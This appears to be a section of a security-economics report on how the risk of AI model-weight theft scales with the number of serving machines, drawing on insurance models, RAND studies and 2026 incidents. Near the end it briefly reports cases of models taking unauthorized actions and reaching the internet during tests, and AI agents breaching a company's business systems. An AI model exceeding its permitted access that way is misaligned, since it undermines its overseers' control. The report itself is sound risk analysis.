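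Correlation across firms is a poor guide to correlation within one. *On the Limits of Cyber-Insurance* (Böhme and Kataria, 2006) treats the two separately. Insider attacks, for example, are highly correlated within a firm but not across firms, according to Cybersecurity Wiki's summary of a related paper by the same researchers, *Models and Measures for Correlation in Cyber-Insurance*. A dishonest administrator may be able to reach every machine in one firm's fleet but none in other firms' fleets. Insider attacks could therefore look independent in an insurer's records even if they were the main part of c.

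Models that assess each machine separately can also miss c. *Modeling Local Exploit Hazard* (2026) estimates the risk that attackers exploit known software vulnerabilities, but leaves stolen credentials and movement between machines for a later extension. Adding up such estimates over a fleet gives part of p·n but omits the risk from a stolen password that opens every machine.

### When all machines share one flaw

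The fixed-plus-linear model assumes that each new machine brings its own independent weaknesses. But operators often install the same software image on every server, and then a flaw in one is a flaw in all. Suppose attackers learn of a usable flaw in the shared software at a rate of r per year, and each machine has a probability h of being attacked before the operator fixes it. Counting all the machines hit through one flaw as one incident,

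λ(n) = r·(1 − (1 − h)^n)

With few machines, each new one noticeably raises the chance that attackers will reach at least one of them in time. With many machines, they almost certainly will, and further copies add practically nothing. With r = 0.11 and h = 0.00105, this model gives the same rates at 100 and 10,000 machines as the fixed-plus-linear one:

| Machines | Fixed plus linear | Power law with β = 0.5 | One shared flaw |
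|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.011 | 0.011 | 0.011 |
| 1,000 | 0.020 | 0.035 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 1.1 | 0.11 |

An analyst with data from only the fleets of 100 and 10,000 machines could not choose between the models, yet their predictions for a million machines differ by a factor of about 90. Data from fleets of intermediate size would help. Over 1,000 fleet-years at 1,000 machines, the models predict 20, 35 and 72 incidents, which are easy to tell apart. Over 100 fleet-years, they predict 2, 3.5 and 7, and chance could easily hide the difference.

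The curvature also differs, because the exponent rises with size in the fixed-plus-linear model and falls when machines share a flaw. Public breach records don't show which pattern is right, since the exponent rises with size in some and falls in others.

Without evidence for one of these models, a range is better justified than a single extrapolated number. If extra machines add some risk but are no riskier on average than the existing ones, a fleet that grows from 10,000 machines to a million will have between 0.11 incidents a year (no increase) and 11 (a proportional increase). The power law's estimate of 1.1 is in the middle of that range on a logarithmic scale, but the data don't make it more likely than either end.

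Using different software on different machines is a common defense against shared flaws, but here it also makes incidents more frequent. If an operator splits 10,000 machines equally between two software systems, each with its own flaws at the same rate, each half has about 0.11 incidents a year and the fleet has about 0.22. Each incident exposes half as many machines. The split therefore helps an operator worried about outages, but it increases the risk of theft if a thief needs only one machine.

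### When growth adds common causes

The constant c stays fixed only if the operator expands without adding anything that exposes the whole fleet. Larger fleets often need more administrators, regions and suppliers, and each can give attackers a new way in. Böhme and colleagues cite the 2013 breach of the US retailer Target, which began with a security hole at one of its suppliers.

An operator's incidents can grow faster than its fleet one year and more slowly the next. Suppose the operator in the first example doubles its fleet from 1,000 to 2,000 machines. If the new machines are in the same data center, the rate rises from 0.02 to 0.03. If they are in a new region, whose administrators and hosting company together add 0.02 to c, the rate rises to 0.05, and the exponent for this step is ln 2.5 / ln 2 = 1.3. Adding another 1,000 machines in the new region would then raise the rate only to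 0.06, an exponent of 0.45.

Hiring administrators steadily as the fleet grows has a less visible effect. If the operator needs one administrator per 1,000 machines, and each administrator's credentials add 0.01 incidents a year, the added risk is 0.00001 per machine, the same as p. At a million machines, this adds about 10 incidents a year and doubles the total. The operator can't separate these incidents from those that start on single machines using incident counts alone, because both grow in proportion to the fleet. This matters for prevention because limiting what each administrator can reach would remove only the incidents that start with administrators' credentials.

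Böhme and colleagues give a formula for risk that passes between connected organizations. With k suppliers, it becomes

P = 1 − (1 − d)·(1 − g·d′)^k

where d is the operator's own yearly chance of a compromise, d′ is each supplier's, and g is the chance that a compromise at a supplier spreads to the operator. If d = 1%, d′ = 5% and g = 20%, each supplier contributes another 1%. The operator's total chance is 2.0% with one supplier and 10.5% with ten.

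A realistic value for g is hard to find. Böhme and colleagues found no study that had measured such dependence in a real network. Suppliers may also depend on one another, and treating them as independent would then overstate the number of separate incidents. *Cloud failure and cyber insurance* (2026), which models outages at cloud providers, assumes positive or weak correlations because historical data are scarce.

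### Data that would tell the models apart

An operator can learn more from its own records than from an exponent estimated across firms, if it records incidents and not just affected machines. The most useful detail to record is how the intruder first got in. The operator can then calculate p by dividing the number of compromises that began with a weakness on one machine by the number of machine-years. It can calculate c by dividing the number that began with a shared credential, a supplier or a central system by the number of years.

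In *A Framework to Quantify the Probability of Future Cyber Loss Events*, Peters and Eian (2026) followed 110,924 machines at 23 organizations for 12 weeks, using software that a security company monitored for its clients. Of 952,770 machine-weeks, 0.134%, or about 1,280, involved a security incident. They trained a model to predict each machine's chance of an incident in the following week, and its predicted probabilities were accurate on average. But the variance in the total number of affected machines was about 37 times what it would be if machines were affected independently.

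Very small correlations can produce that much variation. For n machines with the same risk and a correlation ρ between every pair, the variance of the total is 1 + (n − 1)·ρ times what it would be if the machines were independent. If the figure of 37 applies to weekly totals of about 80,000 machines, ρ is only about 0.0005. A check of a few hundred machines would probably miss a correlation this weak.

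If all the excess variation came from incidents that each hit the same number of machines, that number would be 37, and the 1,280 affected machine-weeks would represent about 35 incidents. This is a rough illustration, not an estimate of c. The weekly share of affected machines ranged from 0.06% to 0.27%, and a general wave of attacks could cause this variation without any common failure inside an organization. The strongest predictor of an incident was whether the same machine had one the week before, so some long incidents may also be counted in several weeks.

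The study's limits would affect most operators' own data too. Twelve weeks is too short to capture rare, large incidents. Some of the recorded cases may not be real compromises, analysts may have missed real ones, and machines without monitoring don't appear in the data.

Records of growth provide a second test. If the operator doubles the machines in one region while another stays the same size, comparing the two over the same months controls for changes in attackers' behavior that affect both. Under the fixed-plus-linear model, the number of incidents that start on single machines should double in the region that grew. If one shared flaw dominates and the region is already large, that number should hardly change. If growth adds common causes, the incident rate should jump when the operator connects a new supplier or gives more people administrator rights, even in months when the number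 of machines stays the same.

The main obstacle is that successful compromises are rare. In the first example, a fleet of 10,000 machines would take about 100 years to have ten single-machine incidents, and even then the estimate of p would have a standard error of about 30%. *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* recommends learning from near misses, as the nuclear industry does. For a fleet, these could include intrusions that a later defense stopped, leaked credentials that nobody used, and successful break-ins by testers the operator hired.

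Counting near misses could make the comparison feasible within a year. If a fleet grows from 10,000 to 20,000 machines, incidents rise from 0.11 to 0.21 a year under the fixed-plus-linear model and don't rise under the shared-flaw model. If near misses are 1,000 times as common as incidents, the fixed-plus-linear model predicts 110 a year before the expansion and 210 after, a difference that chance is very unlikely to produce. The comparison assumes that the same fraction of near misses would become real incidents at both sizes. It also requires equally thorough monitoring before and after the expansion, because better detection would raise the count even if the risk stayed the same.

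## Estimating weight-theft risk as the number of machines grows

Nobody has published an exponent for the theft of model weights. Estimating one from ordinary breaches means using data about customer records, email fraud and ransomware to predict the theft of one large file. Most of the differences between weight theft and these breaches lower the exponent, but some raise the level of risk or hide it.

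### One file instead of many records

Larger companies tend to lose more customer records per breach, so Wheatley and colleagues' estimates imply a higher exponent for records lost (1.26) than for breach frequency (0.6). Expected losses from weight theft, however, grow only as fast as the frequency of theft, because the theft of one complete copy is a total loss.

Partial thefts matter much less. A large model runs on several servers, so a break-in confined to one server may expose only part of a copy. Suppose each copy is split across four servers, and each server has an independent 1% chance of compromise in a year. The chance that attackers compromise all four is 0.01⁴, or one in 100 million. Independent break-ins would therefore almost never give a thief the whole file, although one administrator's credential could. Splitting the model lowers the exponent because it removes most of the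 risk that grows with the number of machines. This argument fails if any single server can fetch the complete file from storage.

Leading models also take up terabytes, which makes unauthorized copying easier to notice or prevent, according to RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024). One longer-term defense the report proposes is a physical limit on the bandwidth between networks that hold weights and the outside world. At 1 megabyte per second, copying out 2 terabytes would take 23 days. But if the limit applies to each machine separately, a fleet ten times larger can send data out ten times as fast, and the time could fall to 2.3 days. A limit on the whole site doesn't weaken as the operator adds machines.

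### Identical machines under central control

Identical servers under the same administrators add few new weaknesses, which also lowers the exponent, but they leave every copy exposed to common causes.

RAND lists 38 ways to steal weights. Twelve depend on credentials, suppliers or people who cooperate with the thief, and none of these obviously becomes more likely when an operator adds a rack of servers. Seven more need physical access, so the risk from them should grow with the number of sites. These are only counts of methods, and some methods are far more common than others.

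The exponent should be higher if the operator grows by giving copies of the model to other organizations. RAND treats this as a separate environment, in which a customer or partner runs the model on its own machines. Each new partner has its own administrators and security weaknesses, so doubling the number of partners could nearly double the risk.

### Thieves who choose their target

States are among the most likely to steal model weights, but most insurance claims come from attacks by criminals who want money. If a state quietly copies a file, the victim may have nothing to claim for, so an exponent estimated from claims mostly reflects attacks by criminals rather than states.

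Since targeted attackers choose a victim for what it holds, a larger fleet probably won't attract many more attempts. It can make each attempt more likely to succeed, but only up to 100%. If half the attempts on the current fleet would succeed, having ten times as many machines can at most double the number of thefts, but if only 1% would succeed, the number could grow tenfold.

RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet protect a model connected to the internet against the most capable attackers. If that is still true, the number of machines makes little difference to the risk from those attackers, because they would probably succeed against a small fleet too. Better defenses would make theft rarer, but the risk could then depend more on the number of machines.

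### Copies that nobody notices

According to RAND, most intrusions by advanced groups last for years before anyone discovers them. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. RAND concludes that estimates based only on detected attacks will be too low.

Discovery can be slow even when a company has good records. In 2026 Anthropic reviewed transcripts of cybersecurity tests for cases where its models had reached the internet. The earliest incidents dated from April, but the company didn't begin the review until July 23. These incidents weren't thefts, and the test machines had no access to Anthropic's sensitive internal systems.

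Undetected thefts make the baseline rate look too low, but their effect on the exponent is harder to predict. A larger fleet copies weights to new machines more often, so an extra copy may be less conspicuous, which would make the recorded exponent lower than the true one. A larger operator may also have better monitoring, which would have the opposite effect. No data show which effect is stronger.

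### Known leaks and the cases of 2026

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public case of anyone stealing weights from a fleet that was serving users. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed theft of weights up to December 2025, and none of the cases made public since then involved theft from such a fleet.

Weights have leaked in other ways. RAND's count of one or perhaps two leaks refers to press reports about LLaMA, a language model from Meta, in March 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in January 2024. Meta had been giving LLaMA's weights to approved researchers, and a copy appeared online about a week after the release. Mistral's chief executive confirmed the other leak and attributed it to an employee of a customer with early access. Both leaks apparently came from people who had permission to use a copy, so neither required a break-in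 to the developer's own machines.

Employees are another route to theft. In March 2024 the US Justice Department announced the indictment of a Google employee accused of copying AI trade secrets from the company's network to a personal account. In October 2026 the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in a meeting room. OpenAI reported no indication that anyone had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested for allegedly hiding recording device in executive meeting room* (2026). The FBI was still investigating at the time.

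Later that month, a security startup called Cathedral disclosed that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through another company's software. The agents took under 12 hours, as Abdullahi (2026) reported in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*. According to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on *The Washington Post*, Anthropic said that the researchers reached limited parts of its sales, personnel and IT systems, but not its model weights or the code of its AI systems. Anthropic also said that the researchers had first spent several days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software, and that its monitoring had flagged some of their activity before they reported it.

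Cathedral and Anthropic disagree about how serious the intrusion was. The statements about weights come from OpenAI and Anthropic, which have an interest in reassuring customers, though no public information contradicts those statements.

Unauthorized use of a model is different from theft of its weights. People who use a model through its normal interface receive its answers but not its weights. In April 2026 Anthropic was investigating a report that members of a private online forum had been using Claude Mythos, a restricted model, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026).

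In these cases, every known route ran through a partner, an employee or a supplier. Operators often add such people and companies as their fleets grow, but they can add servers without adding any of them. The cases therefore fit the idea that most of the risk is common-cause. They are only weak evidence for it, because there are just a handful of them and skilled break-ins to the servers themselves are the thefts most likely to stay hidden.

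### What zero thefts can show

Having no known thefts from serving fleets still puts a limit on the theft rate. If each company suffers λ thefts a year, the chance of seeing none in N company-years is e^(−λN). The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

λ = −ln(0.05)/N ≈ 3/N

Suppose, for illustration, that ten companies have run models worth stealing since the start of 2023. That is about 40 company-years, so the limit is 3/40, or 0.075 thefts per company per year.

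This assumes that every theft would be public by now. If only a share v of thefts has become public, the limit rises to 3/(vN):

| Share of thefts that are public | Upper limit, thefts per company per year |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.075 |
| 57% | 0.13 |
| 20% | 0.38 |
| 5% | 1.5 |

The 57% is the share of thefts expected to be public after four years if every theft eventually becomes public, with exponentially distributed delays averaging two years. If only 5% of thefts become public, the lack of known cases is compatible with every company losing its weights more than once a year.

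Zero thefts say nothing about the exponent, even if all thefts would be visible. If the rate at a fleet of n machines is a·n^β, the chance of no thefts anywhere is

exp(−a·Σn^β)

where the sum runs over all the company-years. For any β, a small enough a makes this chance as close to 100% as one likes. The same record therefore fits an exponent of 0 and an exponent of 1 equally well.

A useful estimate of the exponent would require data on dozens of thefts. If there were 5 thefts from small fleets and 80 from fleets 100 times larger, over equal numbers of company-years, the estimated exponent would be ln 16 / ln 100 = 0.60, with a standard error of √(1/5 + 1/80) / ln 100 = 0.10. Even with 85 thefts, the margin of error would be about 0.2 either way.

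### What RAND and later work say about copies and people

Without such data, the best available guidance is expert judgment. In 2024 Nevo and colleagues recommended that AI companies keep all copies of their weights on a limited number of monitored systems with controlled access, and authorize fewer people to access the weights. They listed both among the urgent priorities, most of which they considered feasible within about a year. Leading companies had not yet fully carried them out.

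Of the two recommendations, having fewer systems with copies reduces the part of the risk that grows with the number of machines in the fixed-plus-linear model, and having fewer people with access reduces the common-cause part. An operator with growing demand can't avoid making more copies, but it can avoid leaving extra copies on poorly protected machines, which RAND lists as a separate route to theft. It can also add servers without giving more people access.

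RAND scores each method of attack from 1 to 5 for how feasible it would be in a single operation against an average technology company, and warns that repeated attempts raise the overall chance of success. The scores summarize the opinions of experts, who agreed less about the most capable attackers than about the others. The scores support the view that fewer copies and fewer people are safer, but RAND doesn't estimate how much risk each copy or person adds, and the scores can't be converted into an exponent.

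RAND's follow-up, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), covers the techniques that companies use to build better models. It contrasts weights, which a company can centralize on secured servers, with techniques, which are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. The number of machines serving a model should therefore have almost no effect on the risk that the techniques are stolen. The experts who took part rated attacks through people as highly feasible for attackers at every level of capability. The report doesn't provide an exponent for weights either.

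Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to its security, reliability and privacy teams, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). It also paused training in some environments to add real-time monitoring and isolate its tests better. Anthropic made these changes after its models took unauthorized actions, not after a theft of weights.

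Such investments make past rates a poor guide, but they also mean that risk may rise less with growth than an exponent suggests. If a fleet's growth alone would multiply the theft rate by 4 and better security halves it, the rate doubles.

### Multipliers for ten times the machines

The next table applies four exponents to a growing fleet. The last column gives the share of today's theft risk that would have to be common-cause for the fixed-plus-linear model to match each exponent's result with ten times as many machines.

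| Exponent | Origin | Risk at 10 times the machines | Risk at 100 times the machines | Equivalent common-cause share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.19 | Public incidents, counting only victims | 1.5 times | 2.4 times | 94% |
| 0.43 | One insurer's price schedule | 2.7 times | 7.2 times | 81% |
| 0.6 | Public breaches at listed companies | 4 times | 16 times | 67% |
| 1 | Independent, equally risky machines | 10 times | 100 times | 0% |

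None of these exponents comes from data on a fleet of machines, and the 0.19 has the weakest basis because its denominator omits firms without incidents. Most counts of infected machines and misused websites give exponents of 0.8 to 0.95, which would multiply the risk by 6 to 9, but these may overstate how fast the number of separate intrusions grows.

If an operator's computing capacity grew 2.6-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI estimates for total computing capacity, the operator would have ten times its current capacity in about two and a half years. The number of machines would grow more slowly, since newer machines are faster.

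### When most of the risk is common-cause

Let w be the share of the current theft risk that comes from common causes. If the operator multiplies its machines by k and the common causes don't change, the risk is multiplied by

w + k·(1 − w)

For ten times the machines, this multiplies the risk by 5.5 if half of it is common-cause, by 1.9 if 90% is, and by 1.1 if 99% is. The 90% figure is close to the multiplier for an exponent of 0.19, so the lowest result in the table could be about right even though the data behind it are misleading.

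A common-cause share of 67% and a power law with an exponent of 0.6 both give a 4-fold rise in risk at ten times the machines. But at 100 times, the common-cause share gives a 34-fold rise, while the power law gives 16-fold.

The known cases and the central management of fleets both suggest that common causes account for most of the risk. For an operator that adds identical machines at existing sites, under the same administrators, a common-cause share above 80% seems plausible, which would put the multiplier between 1 and about 3. This is a judgment, since nobody has published a measurement of w.

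The multiplier is higher if growth also adds common causes. Suppose common causes account for 90% of the initial risk, and the operator adds enough administrators and suppliers to double the common-cause risk while its fleet grows tenfold. The total risk rises by a factor of 2 × 0.9 + 10 × 0.1 = 2.8 instead of 1.9. If the common-cause risk also grows tenfold, for example because every new group of machines belongs to a different partner, the factor is 10 again.

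### Why the baseline is at least as uncertain

The multipliers apply to a base rate. The two known leaks, divided by the 40 company-years assumed earlier, give a base rate of 5% per company per year. With only two events, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.6% to 18%. This 30-fold range is wider than the 6.5-fold range of the multipliers for exponents from 0.19 to 1.

The baseline can therefore affect the order of the final estimates more than the exponent does. A company with a baseline of 0.6% and the worst multiplier, 10, would face 0.06 thefts a year after growing. One with a baseline of 18% and a multiplier of 1.5 would face about 0.28, more than four times as many.

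Even the 30-fold range is probably too narrow. It leaves out undiscovered and undisclosed thefts, and the 40 company-years are a rough assumption. Both leaks also came from copies that the developers had shared, so a company that shares its weights with no one may face a much lower rate of such leaks. If a determined state targets a company, its rate of theft may be higher.

An operator choosing between expanding an existing site and giving copies of the weights to a new partner can compare the two multipliers without knowing the baseline, because the same baseline applies to both. To decide how much to spend on preventing theft, the operator also needs the baseline.

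### More software flaws found in 2026

In 2026, AI has sharply increased the number of software flaws that people find. The exponents in the table are based on older data. The 0.6 comes from breaches between 2006 and 2015, the 0.43 from a price schedule filed by 2021, and the 0.19 from incidents up to 2024. Exponents can also change without a sudden increase like this, as Cyentia's did after 2009.

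The surge in newly found flaws could move the exponent for a fleet in either direction. Suppose 90% of the risk is common-cause, and the new flaws double the chance that attackers compromise any one machine through a weakness of its own. The common-cause share then falls to 82%, and having ten times as many machines multiplies the risk by 2.6 instead of 1.9.

The result is different if the new flaws are in software that all the machines share. In the shared-flaw example from the previous section, each machine has a 0.105% chance of being attacked before the operator fixes a flaw. Growing from 100 to 1,000 machines then multiplies the incident rate by 6.5. If AI helps attackers move faster and raises that chance tenfold, the same growth multiplies the rate by only 1.5. This smaller multiplier doesn't mean less risk, because the incident rate for 100 machines has itself risen 6.5-fold.

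Defenders use AI to find flaws too, and a flaw they fix first can't lead to a theft. Whether attackers or defenders gain more may also depend on fleet size, since a large operator can automate updates but has more machines to restart. Incident and near-miss records from 2026 onward would give an operator a better estimate than any of the older exponents.
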